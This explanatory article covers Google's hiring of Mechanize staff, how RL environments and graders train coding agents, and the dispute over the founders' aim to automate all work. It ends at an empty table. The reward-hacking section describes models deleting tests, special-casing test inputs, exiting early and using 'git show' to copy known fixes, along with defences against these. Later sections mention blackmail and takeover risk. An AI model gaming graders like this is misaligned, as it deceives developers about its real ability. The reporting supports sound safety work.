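# Google's 2026 deal for the staff and technology of the AI startup Mechanize

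## What Mechanize makes and how it is used to train AI models

Mechanize is a San Francisco startup that builds training material for coding agents, which are AI models that write, run and correct software over many steps with little human help. In August and September 2026 Google hired one of its founders, Tamay Besiroglu, and more than a dozen of its engineers into its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. The hiring was complete by 12 September, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese news item based on Business Insider's reporting. Reporters described a non-exclusive licence, which lets Google use Mechanize's technology and leaves Mechanize free to sell it to others. Google did not buy the company. The reported price of more than $1.5 billion comes from four people familiar with the talks, whom Business Insider cited in early August. The Next Web's *Google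 may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* noted that the terms could still change at that point. Neither company appears to have disclosed what Google finally paid.

Mechanize says on its website that it builds "RL environments" and sells them to the leading AI labs. It does not train models or sell a coding assistant to the public. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the lab's software adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to favour better attempts. An RL environment is the simulated workplace where the model makes these attempts, such as a codebase with the tools to edit and run it.

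### Where environments enter training

A large language model is trained in several stages, and environments matter only in the later ones. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chip company NVIDIA, notes that this text usually contains almost no agent interactions, such as step-by-step records of operating a computer. Developers also tend to feed the text to the model in stretches of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, which are too short to hold a large codebase.

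In mid-training, the next stage, the model still predicts the next token, but on data that its developers have selected for a purpose. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists some of these purposes: updating the model's knowledge, strengthening it in a particular field, and preparing it for heavy RL later. Environments contribute indirectly, through rollouts. A rollout is one complete attempt by a model at a task, including each command the model issued and each response it received. The report gives rollouts from an earlier model's RL run as an example of what a lab can add to mid-training. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes generating rollouts specifically for this use, by running an agent in packaged copies of code repositories and keeping the valid, complete attempts.

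Singhal and colleagues measured how much such rollouts improve a model. They mid-trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, mostly natural software data such as whole repositories and proposed code changes, with rollouts making up about a tenth. After identical fine-tuning, the model solved 63.5 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real faults in open-source projects, compared with 59.7 per cent without mid-training and 60.5 per cent with mid-training that excluded rollouts. Most of the gain on this benchmark therefore came from the rollouts. The researchers kept their share low because too much such material can reduce what a model later gains from RL.

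Post-training follows, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates finished examples, and then moving on to RL, which requires an environment. In RL, the lab supplies only the prompts, and the model learns from its own scored attempts. Kourabi and Patel credit post-training with much of the recent progress. They say OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for its flagship releases from o1 to GPT-5, and for 18 months drew its gains from post-training and more RL. Pre-training could draw on the internet, but someone has to build most RL tasks from scratch, which is the work Mechanize sells.

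### One coding task, taken apart

Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, distinguish between an environment and a task. An environment consists of the actions the model can take and the surroundings that determine what those actions do. A task is a prompt and a grader, the program or model that scores the attempt. People in the industry use both terms loosely. A simulated spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has just one because preparing a repository is fairly cheap.

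Suppose a popular web framework had a bug that made its forms reject certain valid dates, and its maintainers later fixed it. The project's repository stores its files and a history of every saved change, or commit. To turn the bug into a task, a builder resets the repository to the commit just before the fix, known as the base commit, and packs it into a container, an isolated software package with the right programming language and libraries installed. The prompt describes the bug much as a user would have reported it. The model can use a command line to search the files, edit them and run the program. When it stops, the grader runs tests that were hidden from the model. It gives credit only if the tests that failed at the base commit now pass and the fix hasn't broken any that passed before.

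Much of this can be automated. Kourabi and Patel describe the pipeline behind SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks. The pipeline started from about 450,000 proposed code changes in 30,000 repositories. A language model worked out how to install each project, and the pipeline then ran the tests with and without the human programmer's solution. It kept a task only if at least one test failed without the solution, every failing test passed with it, and nothing else broke. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than one in twenty of the candidates.

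Mechanize builds its tasks more slowly, taking roughly a week for each. On its page for job applicants, the company compares a task to a take-home assessment for a coding agent. One engineer is responsible for each task from the idea to the final checks, and spends most of that time directing coding agents instead of typing code. The examples on the page involve much more than fixing a known bug. In one, the agent has to question a simulated colleague at length to find the cause of a subtle display fault. In another, it must test a new feature and report any problems. Unit tests alone cannot score this kind of work, so Mechanize combines them with a rubric, a written list of points that a second language model checks in the submitted solution.

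### From a group of rollouts to new weights

During RL, the model attempts the same task several times. The attempts differ because the model's choices are partly random. In one attempt it finds the faulty date check at once, in another it edits the wrong file, and in a third it runs out of time. In the simplest scheme, the grader gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

The next step turns those rewards into a change of weights. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, explain the method that most openly available models use in some variant, Group-Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It compares each rollout with the others in its group. A rollout's advantage is its own reward minus the group's average reward:

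advantage = reward − average reward of the group

The training software then makes the choices in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. Variants of the method rescale the advantage, but the subtraction is the heart of it. With groups of eight rollouts, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Rollouts that pass, out of 8 | Group average | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
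|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none passed | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none failed |

When only one of the eight rollouts passes, the update strongly reinforces it and weakly discourages each of the seven failures. When all eight pass or all eight fail, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The lab has then paid for eight long attempts that contribute nothing to the update, because the rewards don't distinguish better ways of working from worse ones.

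In practice, groups are often larger than eight. Chen and colleagues say that 8 or 16 rollouts are usual, with 64 for some hard tasks, such as writing low-level code for graphics chips. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used batches of 16 prompts with 64 rollouts each, or 1,024 attempts per batch, for its coding agent. The updated model then generates more rollouts, and the cycle repeats.

Chen and colleagues also got uniform groups in their own experiments. In a run with the open model GLM-5, an average of 55 per cent of the problems were so easy that every rollout passed. The average reward stayed flat. The 128 chips assigned to computing updates were idle 74 per cent of the time, partly because the system discarded so many finished groups. In a run with a Qwen model, the tasks were slightly too hard, and the number of groups without a single success jumped after the first update.

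### How hard a task should be

Builders therefore aim for a band of difficulty, which they measure by the pass rate, the share of rollouts that succeed. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum of around 2 to 3 per cent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts (about 1.6 or 0.8 per cent). The reasoning behind both rules is the same. A task with a 2 per cent pass rate will produce at least one success in about 15 per cent of groups of eight rollouts and about 73 per cent of groups of 64, so a lab that can run larger groups can train on harder tasks.

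A pass rate of zero may also mean that the task is impossible. The prompt may leave out a necessary detail, or the grader may reject every correct answer. One founder told Barber and Denain that such a task is acceptable only if another person has solved it without seeing the solution.

One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70 per cent of the time. The model can still learn from such a task, because by the arithmetic above, a group of eight attempts will contain both passes and failures about 94 times in 100. The cut-off seems to reflect a judgement that the same computing power would do more good on a harder task. The interviewee also favoured a mixture of pass rates, with some tasks at 0 per cent, some at 5 and some at 30, so that tasks now out of reach become learnable as the model improves.

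A task is therefore useful for training only for a limited time. Labs use each one more than once, and *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay on Mechanize's website, takes five uses across research and production runs as a conservative figure. But each improvement in the models makes more of the existing tasks easy. Mechanize tells applicants that newcomers usually underestimate current agents, and advises them to make their first idea for a task ten times harder.

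### Reward hacking and the work of grading

This training depends on a high score meaning that the model did the task. But a model can get a high score from the grader without doing what the task asked, which is called reward hacking. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists several known forms in software tasks: changing or deleting the tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, and ending the program early with a signal that means success.

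In a less obvious form, the model exploits the repository's history. In the example of the date bug, the maintainers fixed the fault long ago. If the builder copied the whole repository and only reset the files to an earlier state, the container may still hold the later commits, including the fix. This happened in experiments for *Maco-RL* (2026), where a model working on a task from the web framework Django used "git show", an ordinary command for displaying old commits, to retrieve the official fix, and then changed the function to match. The repaired code presumably worked, but the model had practised looking up an answer, which is little use to a customer whose bug nobody has fixed.

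The weight update reinforces the habit. If seven honest rollouts fail on a hard task and an eighth copies the fix, the copy receives an advantage of +0.875 and the honest attempts receive negative ones. The shortcut therefore gains most on the tasks where the model has most to learn. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes the same dynamic, in which training strengthens any channel that raises reward until reward can rise no further. Most of the training collections in that project came with the later history intact, so the answer was already inside the container and cutting off the network would not have helped.

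Such leaks also distort published scores. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) found the same fault in official container images for SWE-bench. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tested eight models on 300 tasks in several programming languages before and after deleting the future commits. None scored higher afterwards. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 fell by 8 percentage points, Kimi 2.6 by 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2. Scores vary somewhat between runs, so copying may not explain every lost point, but a fall of 8 points is larger than many of the differences developers use to rank their models.

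Deleting the later commits blocks one way to cheat. *Maco-RL* also had to remove compiled files, installed copies of the same project and duplicate source folders, and restore the test files before grading in case the model had altered them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used a separate "hack agent" to search its environments for exploits, fixed the ones it found, and repeated the search until the agent found no more. This is a sensible procedure, but exploits that the agent could not find may remain.

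Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. A grader can also wrongly reject good work. Mechanize gives two examples. In one, the grader looked for a specific parameter name that the model had no way of knowing. In the other, the prompt told the model to push its work to the main branch. The model made its own copy of the repository and pushed to the main branch there, but the grader checked the original and gave a score of zero. Such mistakes harm RL training because a sound attempt that scores zero in a group where some attempts pass gets a negative advantage, and the update steers the model away from it.

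Tightening a grader against one kind of error can easily worsen the other. Automated tests give the same verdict each time, but the prompt must specify every name and format the tests require, which makes the task less like real work. A language model grading with a rubric can accept unforeseen solutions, but may grade the same solution inconsistently. Mechanize says that coming up with a task idea and writing a first grader are usually the easy part, and that most of the effort goes into revising the grader until it is robust, fair and consistent. Its engineers read many rollouts of each task and must explain in writing why leading models fail it, to make sure that flaws in the task aren't causing the failures.

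### What labs do with an environment

Environments are used mainly for reinforcement learning. An employee of one environment startup told Barber and Denain that requests for this use outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one.

A benchmark needs the same parts (a prompt, a workplace and a grader), but the lab only records the score and does not update the model's weights. Mechanize's public example is GBA Eval, which gives a coding agent 24 hours to write an emulator of the Game Boy Advance games console from scratch, according to 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026). Mechanize has also advertised for a research engineer to build tests for misaligned behaviour in models, at a salary of $500,000.

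Environments can also supply examples for supervised training. A lab has a capable model attempt the tasks, keeps the rollouts that succeed and trains on them as text, either in mid-training or in fine-tuning. This requires only one good rollout per task, whereas RL needs a group with mixed results and a grader that can tell them apart. Leaked answers are still a problem, so Singhal and colleagues filtered out rollouts in which the agent had taken the solution from the repository's history or the internet. One startup founder said that labs behind the frontier lean towards supervised training because large-scale RL is hard to set up. Sellers often cannot tell whether a customer plans to use an environment for supervised training or RL. IT之家 reported that the staff who moved from Mechanize to Google work mainly on mid-training, which suggests that Google may use environments for supervised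 training.

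## The founding of Mechanize and the dispute over automating all work, from April 2025

Mechanize's founders, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, had all worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that studies what drives AI progress and forecasts its effects on the economy and society. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch in 2022, and Barnett and Erdil were researchers there. Barnett had already left when the three announced Mechanize in April 2025. Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay at Epoch for about another month, Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*.

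### The announcement and the first investors

In an announcement dated 17 April, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said Mechanize's purpose was to enable "the full automation of the economy". They planned to build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data covering everything people do in their jobs, including completing long assignments with no clear measure of success, working with colleagues, and changing plans after an interruption. Besiroglu told TechCrunch that the company would start with white-collar work, which needs no robots.

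The founders sized their market by total wages, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide. Mechanize could never collect more than a small fraction of that. Employers would switch to AI largely because it cost less than the staff it replaced, and most of what they spent on it would go to the companies running the models, not to a supplier of training material.

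The first backers were the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Google's Jeff Dean, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, and Marcus Abramovitch. *You Better Mechanize* (Mowshowitz, 2025) reproduced the announcement that month with Dean's name included, but his name is missing from the later copy on Mechanize's website. Dean, one of Google's best-known AI scientists, had backed the startup about 16 months before Google hired from it.

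The announcement drew ridicule, and in June 2025 the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose profiled the company. The Star's reprint, *This AI company wants to take your job* (2025), opens with Roose recalling that technology executives used to insist they were "augmenting" workers. Besiroglu said at an event in San Francisco that the company wanted a fully automated economy "as fast as possible", according to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025). The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job 'as Fast as Possible'* attributed this bluntness partly to a wish for attention. The founders also published long arguments for their position, which deserve an answer whatever the motive.

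### Why they bet on ordinary work

The announcement contrasted ordinary labour with "geniuses in a data center", a phrase that echoes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei thinks AI matters most because it will make scientific discoveries. The founders expected more of the value to come from AI doing the work that most people are paid to do.

Besiroglu and Erdil defended this bet in a long interview with Patel, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who disagreed with much of it, went through their arguments one by one. They argued that a lack of good reasoning is not holding the economy back. A job consists of many different tasks, so an AI that can book flights doesn't replace a travel agent, who spends most of the day on other things. They also doubted that AI would soon speed up its own development. In their view, progress had come mostly from more computing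 power, which had grown by ten orders of magnitude in ten years and could grow by perhaps three more before slowing. They did not expect an AI that could do everything a remote employee does until 2040 to 2045.

Mowshowitz replied that partial automation can still remove most of the jobs. If AI does 90 per cent of the work of ten people, one person can do the rest and the employer can dismiss the other nine. Mowshowitz also thought better reasoning would help remove the other bottlenecks, and that more efficient methods could make up for slower growth in computing power. The arithmetic in the first point is right, but it assumes that demand for the work doesn't grow as it gets cheaper.

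Despite their long timelines, the founders expected an economy that doubles every year or two, which means growing by 41 to 100 per cent a year. At 3 per cent growth, doubling takes about 23 years. Their reasoning depends on money being able to increase the supply of labour. Today a company that buys more machines eventually runs short of people to operate them. If it could also buy workers, in the form of AI and robots, it could reinvest its output in more of both.

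They chose to begin with software engineering, but their essay on it, *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), is more cautious than the announcement. It predicted that AI would soon write the vast majority of code without eliminating most engineers' jobs. Compilers already write nearly all machine code, and programming libraries have cut the labour of building a website since 2000, yet the number of software engineers has grown. Engineers would spend more time deciding what to build, testing it and coordinating with other teams. An AI could replace them completely only if it could do nearly everything a person can do at a computer, and by then it might already have taken over much other office work. They concluded that software engineering could be among both the first and the last white-collar jobs to be automated.

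### Wages and the distribution of the gains

In his first public answer on wages, Besiroglu said they would rise because people would be "more valuable in complementary roles that AI cannot perform". This is plausible while automation is partial, but the fully automated economy that Mechanize was founded to bring about would have no such roles.

Barnett had been much bleaker earlier in 2025, in an article that *Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025) quotes at length. Barnett estimated the chance that human wages would fall below subsistence, the minimum a person needs to stay alive, at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Barnett argued that investment cannot expand resources such as land and energy indefinitely, so as AI workers multiply, each worker, human or artificial, will have less of them to work with, and employers will pay less for an additional worker. Technological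 progress can offset this for a while, but Barnett expected it to slow eventually.

A textbook formula makes the mechanism visible:

output = technology × labour^0.7 × (land and energy)^0.3

If AI multiplied the workforce by 1,000 while technology, land and energy stayed the same, output would rise about 126-fold, but each worker's wage would fall to about an eighth of its old level. Technology would have to become eight times as productive to restore the wage. Nearly all the new income would go to whoever owns the AI workers, the land and the energy. The exponents and the factor of 1,000 are illustrative, and Barnett's own estimate does not depend on them. The example shows that abundance and a collapse of wages can have the same cause.

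The founders' case therefore depends on people having income from sources other than work. Besiroglu pointed to rents, dividends and welfare payments. According to The New Republic's *The Left-Wing Policy That AI Evangelists Suddenly Love* (2025), he said in Roose's profile that AI would create enough wealth to give laid-off workers a universal basic income and a high standard of living. In a later essay, which Drago also quotes, Mechanize argues that rich countries already redistribute income on a huge scale, even though the wealthy would prefer that they didn't. Mechanize infers from this that the wealthy have less political power than people suppose, and that the gains from automation will be widely shared.

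Luke Drago, who co-founded a startup that builds AI for individual workers, answers that governments have looked after their citizens partly because they needed them. He draws a comparison with countries that live on oil. Mechanize cites Qatar as a success, but in many other such countries the rulers grew rich and invested little in the population because their revenue didn't depend on it. The exceptions tend to be places where citizens could credibly threaten the rulers' power, and automated policing could remove that threat. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to the founders by a writer who shares their belief that technology shapes societies, likewise argues that if the way a society produces its wealth determines how it is governed, a government that no longer needs its people's labour is a frightening prospect.

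Drago has the stronger argument. Today's redistribution developed in countries whose voters are also their workforce, so it is weak evidence of what would happen in a country where they are not. Barnett had conceded that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and that advanced AI could well leave them worse off in that case. The outcome depends on who owns the AI and who controls the government, and Mechanize's products affect neither. A comment in The New Republic, republished by the American advocacy group Economic Security Project, was also about concentrated ownership. Its argument was that social policy would not be enough without a policy for concentrated markets.

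### Whether automating work makes AI more dangerous

Researchers who worry about AI safety had a different complaint. In one of several objections Mowshowitz collected, Jan Kulveit wrote that pursuing full automation without an answer to "gradual disempowerment" was as unwise as racing to superintelligence without a plan to control it. The term refers to people losing influence step by step as AI takes over the work that gave them a say. Anthony Aguirre said he had huge respect for the founders' earlier work, but he expected full automation to be a great loss for most people and to contribute directly to runaway growth in machine intelligence.

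Not everyone worried about AI agreed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh saw Mechanize as a welcome move towards specialised AI and away from general superintelligence. In *Is o3 AGI?*, an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, Mowshowitz and the host both leaned towards favouring the automation of mundane work, at least with the details set aside. But Richard Ngo replied to Ó hÉigeartaigh that an AI able to finish long, ill-defined tasks, coordinate with others and work around obstacles was among the least specialised products any company had pitched. Those abilities would be as useful to an AI acting against its owners' wishes as to one working in an accounts department.

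Mowshowitz thought the disagreement was largely about timing. If superintelligence is 20 years away, automating office work brings benefits early and leaves time to prepare, but if superintelligence is close, that automation makes it arrive even sooner. The founders' argument that selling their product is safe therefore relies on their long timelines.

The founders gave a fuller reply in November 2025 with *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a critique of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods will produce superhuman AI with alien goals, and that this AI will kill everyone. They compare training to evolution, which gave people tastes that nobody could have predicted from the pressure to reproduce. The founders object that natural selection can act only on the genome, which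 contains nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly. They think training is more like human learning, in which a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably grow up to condemn it too.

The founders also dispute the evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of models blackmailing people, cheating on coding tasks and making antisemitic remarks. The founders think these behaviours are rare and look like human vices. This is a fair reply to the claim that AI minds are alien, but it is less reassuring than they suggest, since a powerful system with ordinary human vices could do a great deal of harm. Cheating on coding tasks is the reward hacking that Mechanize's engineers spend much of their time trying to prevent, and the founders' essay counts it among the most plausible future risks.

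The book mainly warns that engineers will get only one try, because a hostile superintelligence will not allow them a second. The founders answer that power comes in degrees. Microsoft, for example, is hard to shut down but cannot take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can observe faults and correct them. They cite OpenAI's models, which became more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as the company released them, saw problems and fixed them.

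Critics usually reply that success with weak systems cannot show that the methods will still work once a system is strong enough to resist correction. A reader of Barnett and colleagues' repost on the Effective Altruism Forum also objected to treating empirical evidence as the only kind that counts. A simpler objection is that correcting faults version by version takes time, while the founders want full automation as fast as possible. If their account of how AI becomes safe is right, that is a reason to go slower, or at least to explain why a faster pace leaves enough time.

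The essay also addresses only some of the criticism. Kulveit worries that people could lose their influence to AI systems that do exactly what their owners ask, even if those systems have no alien goals and never rise up against humans.

### The break with Epoch's supporters

Some of the anger came from people who had thought the founders were on their side. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a "traitor". Another X user took the announcement as near confirmation that "Epoch research was directly feeding into frontier capability work". TechCrunch's *Famed AI researcher launches controversial startup to replace all human workers everywhere* (2025) quoted an Epoch director who posted: "Yay just what I wanted for my bday: a comms crisis."

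Ngo made the most careful version of the charge, arguing that people who study AI safety are good at finding ways to control AI progress, such as tests of AI's most worrying abilities, and that sooner or later somebody uses them. Ngo had warned in December 2024 that publishing such tests was very similar to what one would do to speed up automated AI research. Mechanize fits this description closely because a benchmark and a training environment have the same parts, so people who know how to measure what AI cannot yet do also know what to build to teach it.

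Besiroglu disputed that the founders had ever belonged to the AI safety community. Tao Lin, who had known all three for some years, agreed, saying they had discussed the risks in good faith but had never seemed opposed to faster progress. Ngo partly accepted the correction but said the founders had benefited enough from the community for the point to stand. Oliver Habryka argued that Epoch had publicly presented itself as concerned with safety, and quoted a statement from three months earlier in which its director, Jaime Sevilla, said he took AI risks seriously.

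Sevilla's remark is poor evidence about the other three. People at one institute can disagree, and a person can take a risk seriously and still want faster progress. The accusation of betrayal looks weak on this evidence. Ngo's point doesn't depend on it, because knowledge gathered for public use can speed up AI whatever the intent. Other evaluators may also suffer if AI companies or donors begin to wonder where the evaluators' staff will work next.

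### What one company's restraint would change

The founders answered that somebody else would do the work anyway, which, if correct, would weaken most of these objections. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, October 2025) compared humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers only delay the water's arrival at the bottom.

They first cite inventions that several people made independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The essay adds that societies with no contact, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs, separately developed irrigation, currency and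 bureaucracy.

Drago replies that the same history is full of inventions that people missed or neglected. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts, which a lack of draught animals doesn't fully explain, since a wheelbarrow needs none. The Greeks built a mechanical computer for astronomy in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. These cases show that societies don't all develop the same things in the same order. But they are weaker evidence about an industry in which many well-funded companies are pursuing the same goal at once, so the aluminium process is a better guide to whether another company would step in.

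The founders argue in the essay that bans on nuclear power and human cloning could work because coal and gas did the same job as nuclear power, and the benefits of cloning would take decades to arrive. Countries did not give up nuclear weapons, which had no substitute. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but the effort collapsed within five years. The founders conclude that nobody can hold back a technology that brings a large and rapid advantage.

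Drago objects that this rule can't be proved wrong, because any technology that people did abandon must, by definition, not have offered a decisive advantage. The founders made the same objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument a month later. Drago also uses the energy example against the founders. Wind and solar power were once too expensive to compete, and governments and investors supported them until they could, so a substitute may exist because people decided early enough to pay for it.

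For AI, the possible substitute is software that helps people work instead of replacing them. The founders think it will lose to full automation, because a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Drago thinks tools for individuals could improve faster because they have more customers. But he admits that both futures are speculative, and warns that demand for these tools will shrink if many of their buyers lose their incomes first. The founders' argument seems stronger for work where the customer cares only about the result. But if Drago is right about demand, the order in which the two kinds of AI arrive could decide which survives, and a company that speeds up one kind would influence the outcome.

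Even if the automation of all work were inevitable, the way it happened would not be. *Water Above the Ocean* gives the example of the British Empire, which was bound to lose its colonies. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands. *Human agency at stake*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, likewise accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what limits human agency. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) concludes that the prominent debates about AI's future are mostly philosophical disagreements about technological change, which would explain why neither side's historical examples persuade the other.

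Suppose, though, that the founders are right and Mechanize can change only the date. The effect of its work is then roughly

years gained × (benefit of each year sooner − harm of each year sooner)

If other companies would soon have done the same work, Mechanize brings automation forward by only a short time, which reduces both the harm and the good it does by the same proportion. The founders cannot use their own replaceability to excuse the risks and still take credit for bringing the benefits forward. Whether or not automation is inevitable, Mechanize's net effect is positive only if the benefits of earlier automation exceed the harms.

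It is also uncertain how replaceable they were. Even in objecting, Aguirre conceded that many of the world's biggest companies were already trying to automate work. But Drago points out that few people can advance the field, and that Meta reportedly offered one researcher more than a billion dollars. The price reported during Google's talks with Mechanize suggests that Google did not expect to find an equivalent team quickly.

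So the argument also needs the premise that each year of haste does more good than harm, which the metaphor of the stream and the valley doesn't establish. Barnett has a reason to believe this premise. According to Drago, he said that the aim in founding Mechanize was to extend human life, and anyone who expects AI to cure ageing will think that each year of delay means more deaths. *Water Above the Ocean* also considers the people who would die while waiting, but still objects that haste leaves societies less time to prepare for engineered plagues, cyberattacks and the loss of their citizens' economic power. *The future of AI is already written* addresses this trade-off in two short paragraphs near the end, which describe the benefits but don't quantify the risks.

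## The case for expensive training tasks, and what the market paid, June 2025 to July 2026

Mechanize could bring the automation of work forward only if training on its tasks also made models better at work the company had never simulated. In June 2025, its founders explained why they expected this in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They compared reinforcement learning with language models before OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Until then, developers usually pre-trained a model on general text and then fine-tuned it for one job, such as translation. GPT-3 could pick up a new job from a few examples in its prompt, and it often beat the specialised models. The improvement came from scaling up the model and its training.

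The founders thought RL was still at the earlier stage. Labs trained models in a few narrow environments, and the skills models learned there broke down quickly in unfamiliar settings. A model that practises in a few environments can score well with habits that work only there, such as always editing the file that the prompt mentions. Across thousands of varied environments, those habits should fail often enough for training to favour more general ones. The founders predicted that RL on this scale would produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

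They also estimated how much practice material this would take. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its R1 model on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes a problem, a person working without a break would need about six years to do them all. The RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. A run a thousand times larger would cost about as much computing as the pre-training of a leading model. If the lab reused each problem as often as DeepSeek did, the material would have to grow in proportion:

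6 years × (6 × 10²⁶ ÷ 6 × 10²³) = 6,000 years

The founders settled on an order of magnitude of about 10,000 years, and compared it with the labour that went into Windows Server 2008 or the video game GTA V. The comparison probably understates the work required, because the six-year figure for R1 is based on 24 hours of work a day, whereas estimates for software projects are normally in working years of about 2,000 hours. Converted to working years, 6,000 years becomes about 26,000.

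### Replication training

To supply so many tasks, the founders proposed replication training, in which a model receives a detailed specification of existing software and must write a program that behaves exactly like it. For a command-line tool that encrypts files, a grader could run both programs on thousands of inputs and compare the outputs. The founders suggested starting with small tools that implement obscure algorithms and moving on to websites, professional software and games.

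The approach is attractive partly because the internet is full of software, just as it was full of text for pre-training. Grading is also unusually objective, since the copy either matches the original or it doesn't. The founders expected the exercise to teach habits that models lacked in mid-2025, such as following long instructions exactly, noticing their own earlier mistakes, and persisting with a project that would take a person months instead of settling for something that looks good enough.

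They admitted that thorough tests would still take a lot of engineering, and that programmers seldom need an exact copy of an existing program. The parallel with pre-training is also imperfect. A developer can train a model on a web page almost as is, but to turn a program into a task, someone must first write a specification complete enough for the model to match the original without guessing. Leaks are also a danger. If the original program is still in the container, the model can call it instead of rebuilding it, and if the source code is public, the model may have memorized it during pre-training.

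### Whether the skills would transfer

The larger doubt is whether a model that becomes good at copying software becomes good at anything else. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) gives a reason for scepticism. In pre-training, a model learns from every token, gaining perhaps 3 bits of information from each by the later stages. (One bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.) In RL with a pass-or-fail grader, the model gets at most one bit from a whole attempt, however long. When attempts run to a million tokens, RL provides something like a millionth as much information for the same amount of computing.

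Yet RL had plainly worked, which the essay explains by saying that RL builds deep skill in a narrow area. DeepMind once hoped that an agent trained on one Atari game would learn others faster, but the training usually hindered it. Its superhuman Go program could not have played noughts and crosses. If the same holds for language models, RL will improve them mainly in the subjects that labs choose to train on.

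The Atari and Go examples are weak evidence against Mechanize's proposal. Those agents started with no general knowledge and practised a single game, and the founders also think narrow RL generalises badly. The limit on information is a stronger objection because it applies however varied the tasks are. But it is only an upper limit, and as the essay points out, learning whether a long piece of work succeeded may be more useful than predicting the exact wording of a hasty online comment.

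The industry's experience suggests that training on one task helps more with similar tasks than with different ones. One founder of an environment startup told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks were easy to make but improved other abilities less, and a researcher at a smaller lab wanted tasks that draw on common skills. Replication training should therefore help most with software that has a clear specification, and less with deciding what to build. Mechanize's founders did not expect it to automate all labour. They thought it could make a model an excellent programmer but leave it poor at management, and that some later method would have to supply the missing skills.

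*Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), a LessWrong post, questioned whether there would be a "moment". It argued that labs had been acquiring better environments throughout late 2024 and 2025, so further improvements would keep progress at its existing pace and probably not cause a jump. Labs need a steady supply of better tasks whether or not there is a jump, so this matters less than it might seem for a company selling environments.

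### The computing cost of one task

In August 2025, Erdil and his co-founders argued in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that a lab should base what it pays for a task on what it will spend on computing to train with it. They valued the computing at $15 per million tokens, the price xAI charged outside developers for text generated by its Grok 4 model.

An attempt at a SWE-bench Verified problem took about 20,000 tokens on average. In Mechanize's experience, attempts at the most advanced training tasks already took about 100,000, and Epoch AI had found that such transcripts were growing about fivefold a year. The founders therefore expected 500,000 tokens per attempt within a year. With groups of 64 attempts, as DeepSeek used for R1, the cost of using one task in one training run would be:

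500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 attempts = $480

At the founders' conservative figure of five uses per task, the total comes to $2,400.

The table repeats the calculation for all three lengths. The last column uses $5 per million tokens, in case the market price is three times the actual cost of computing.

| Tokens per attempt | One attempt | One run of 64 attempts | Five runs | Five runs at $5 per million |
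|---|---|---|---|---|
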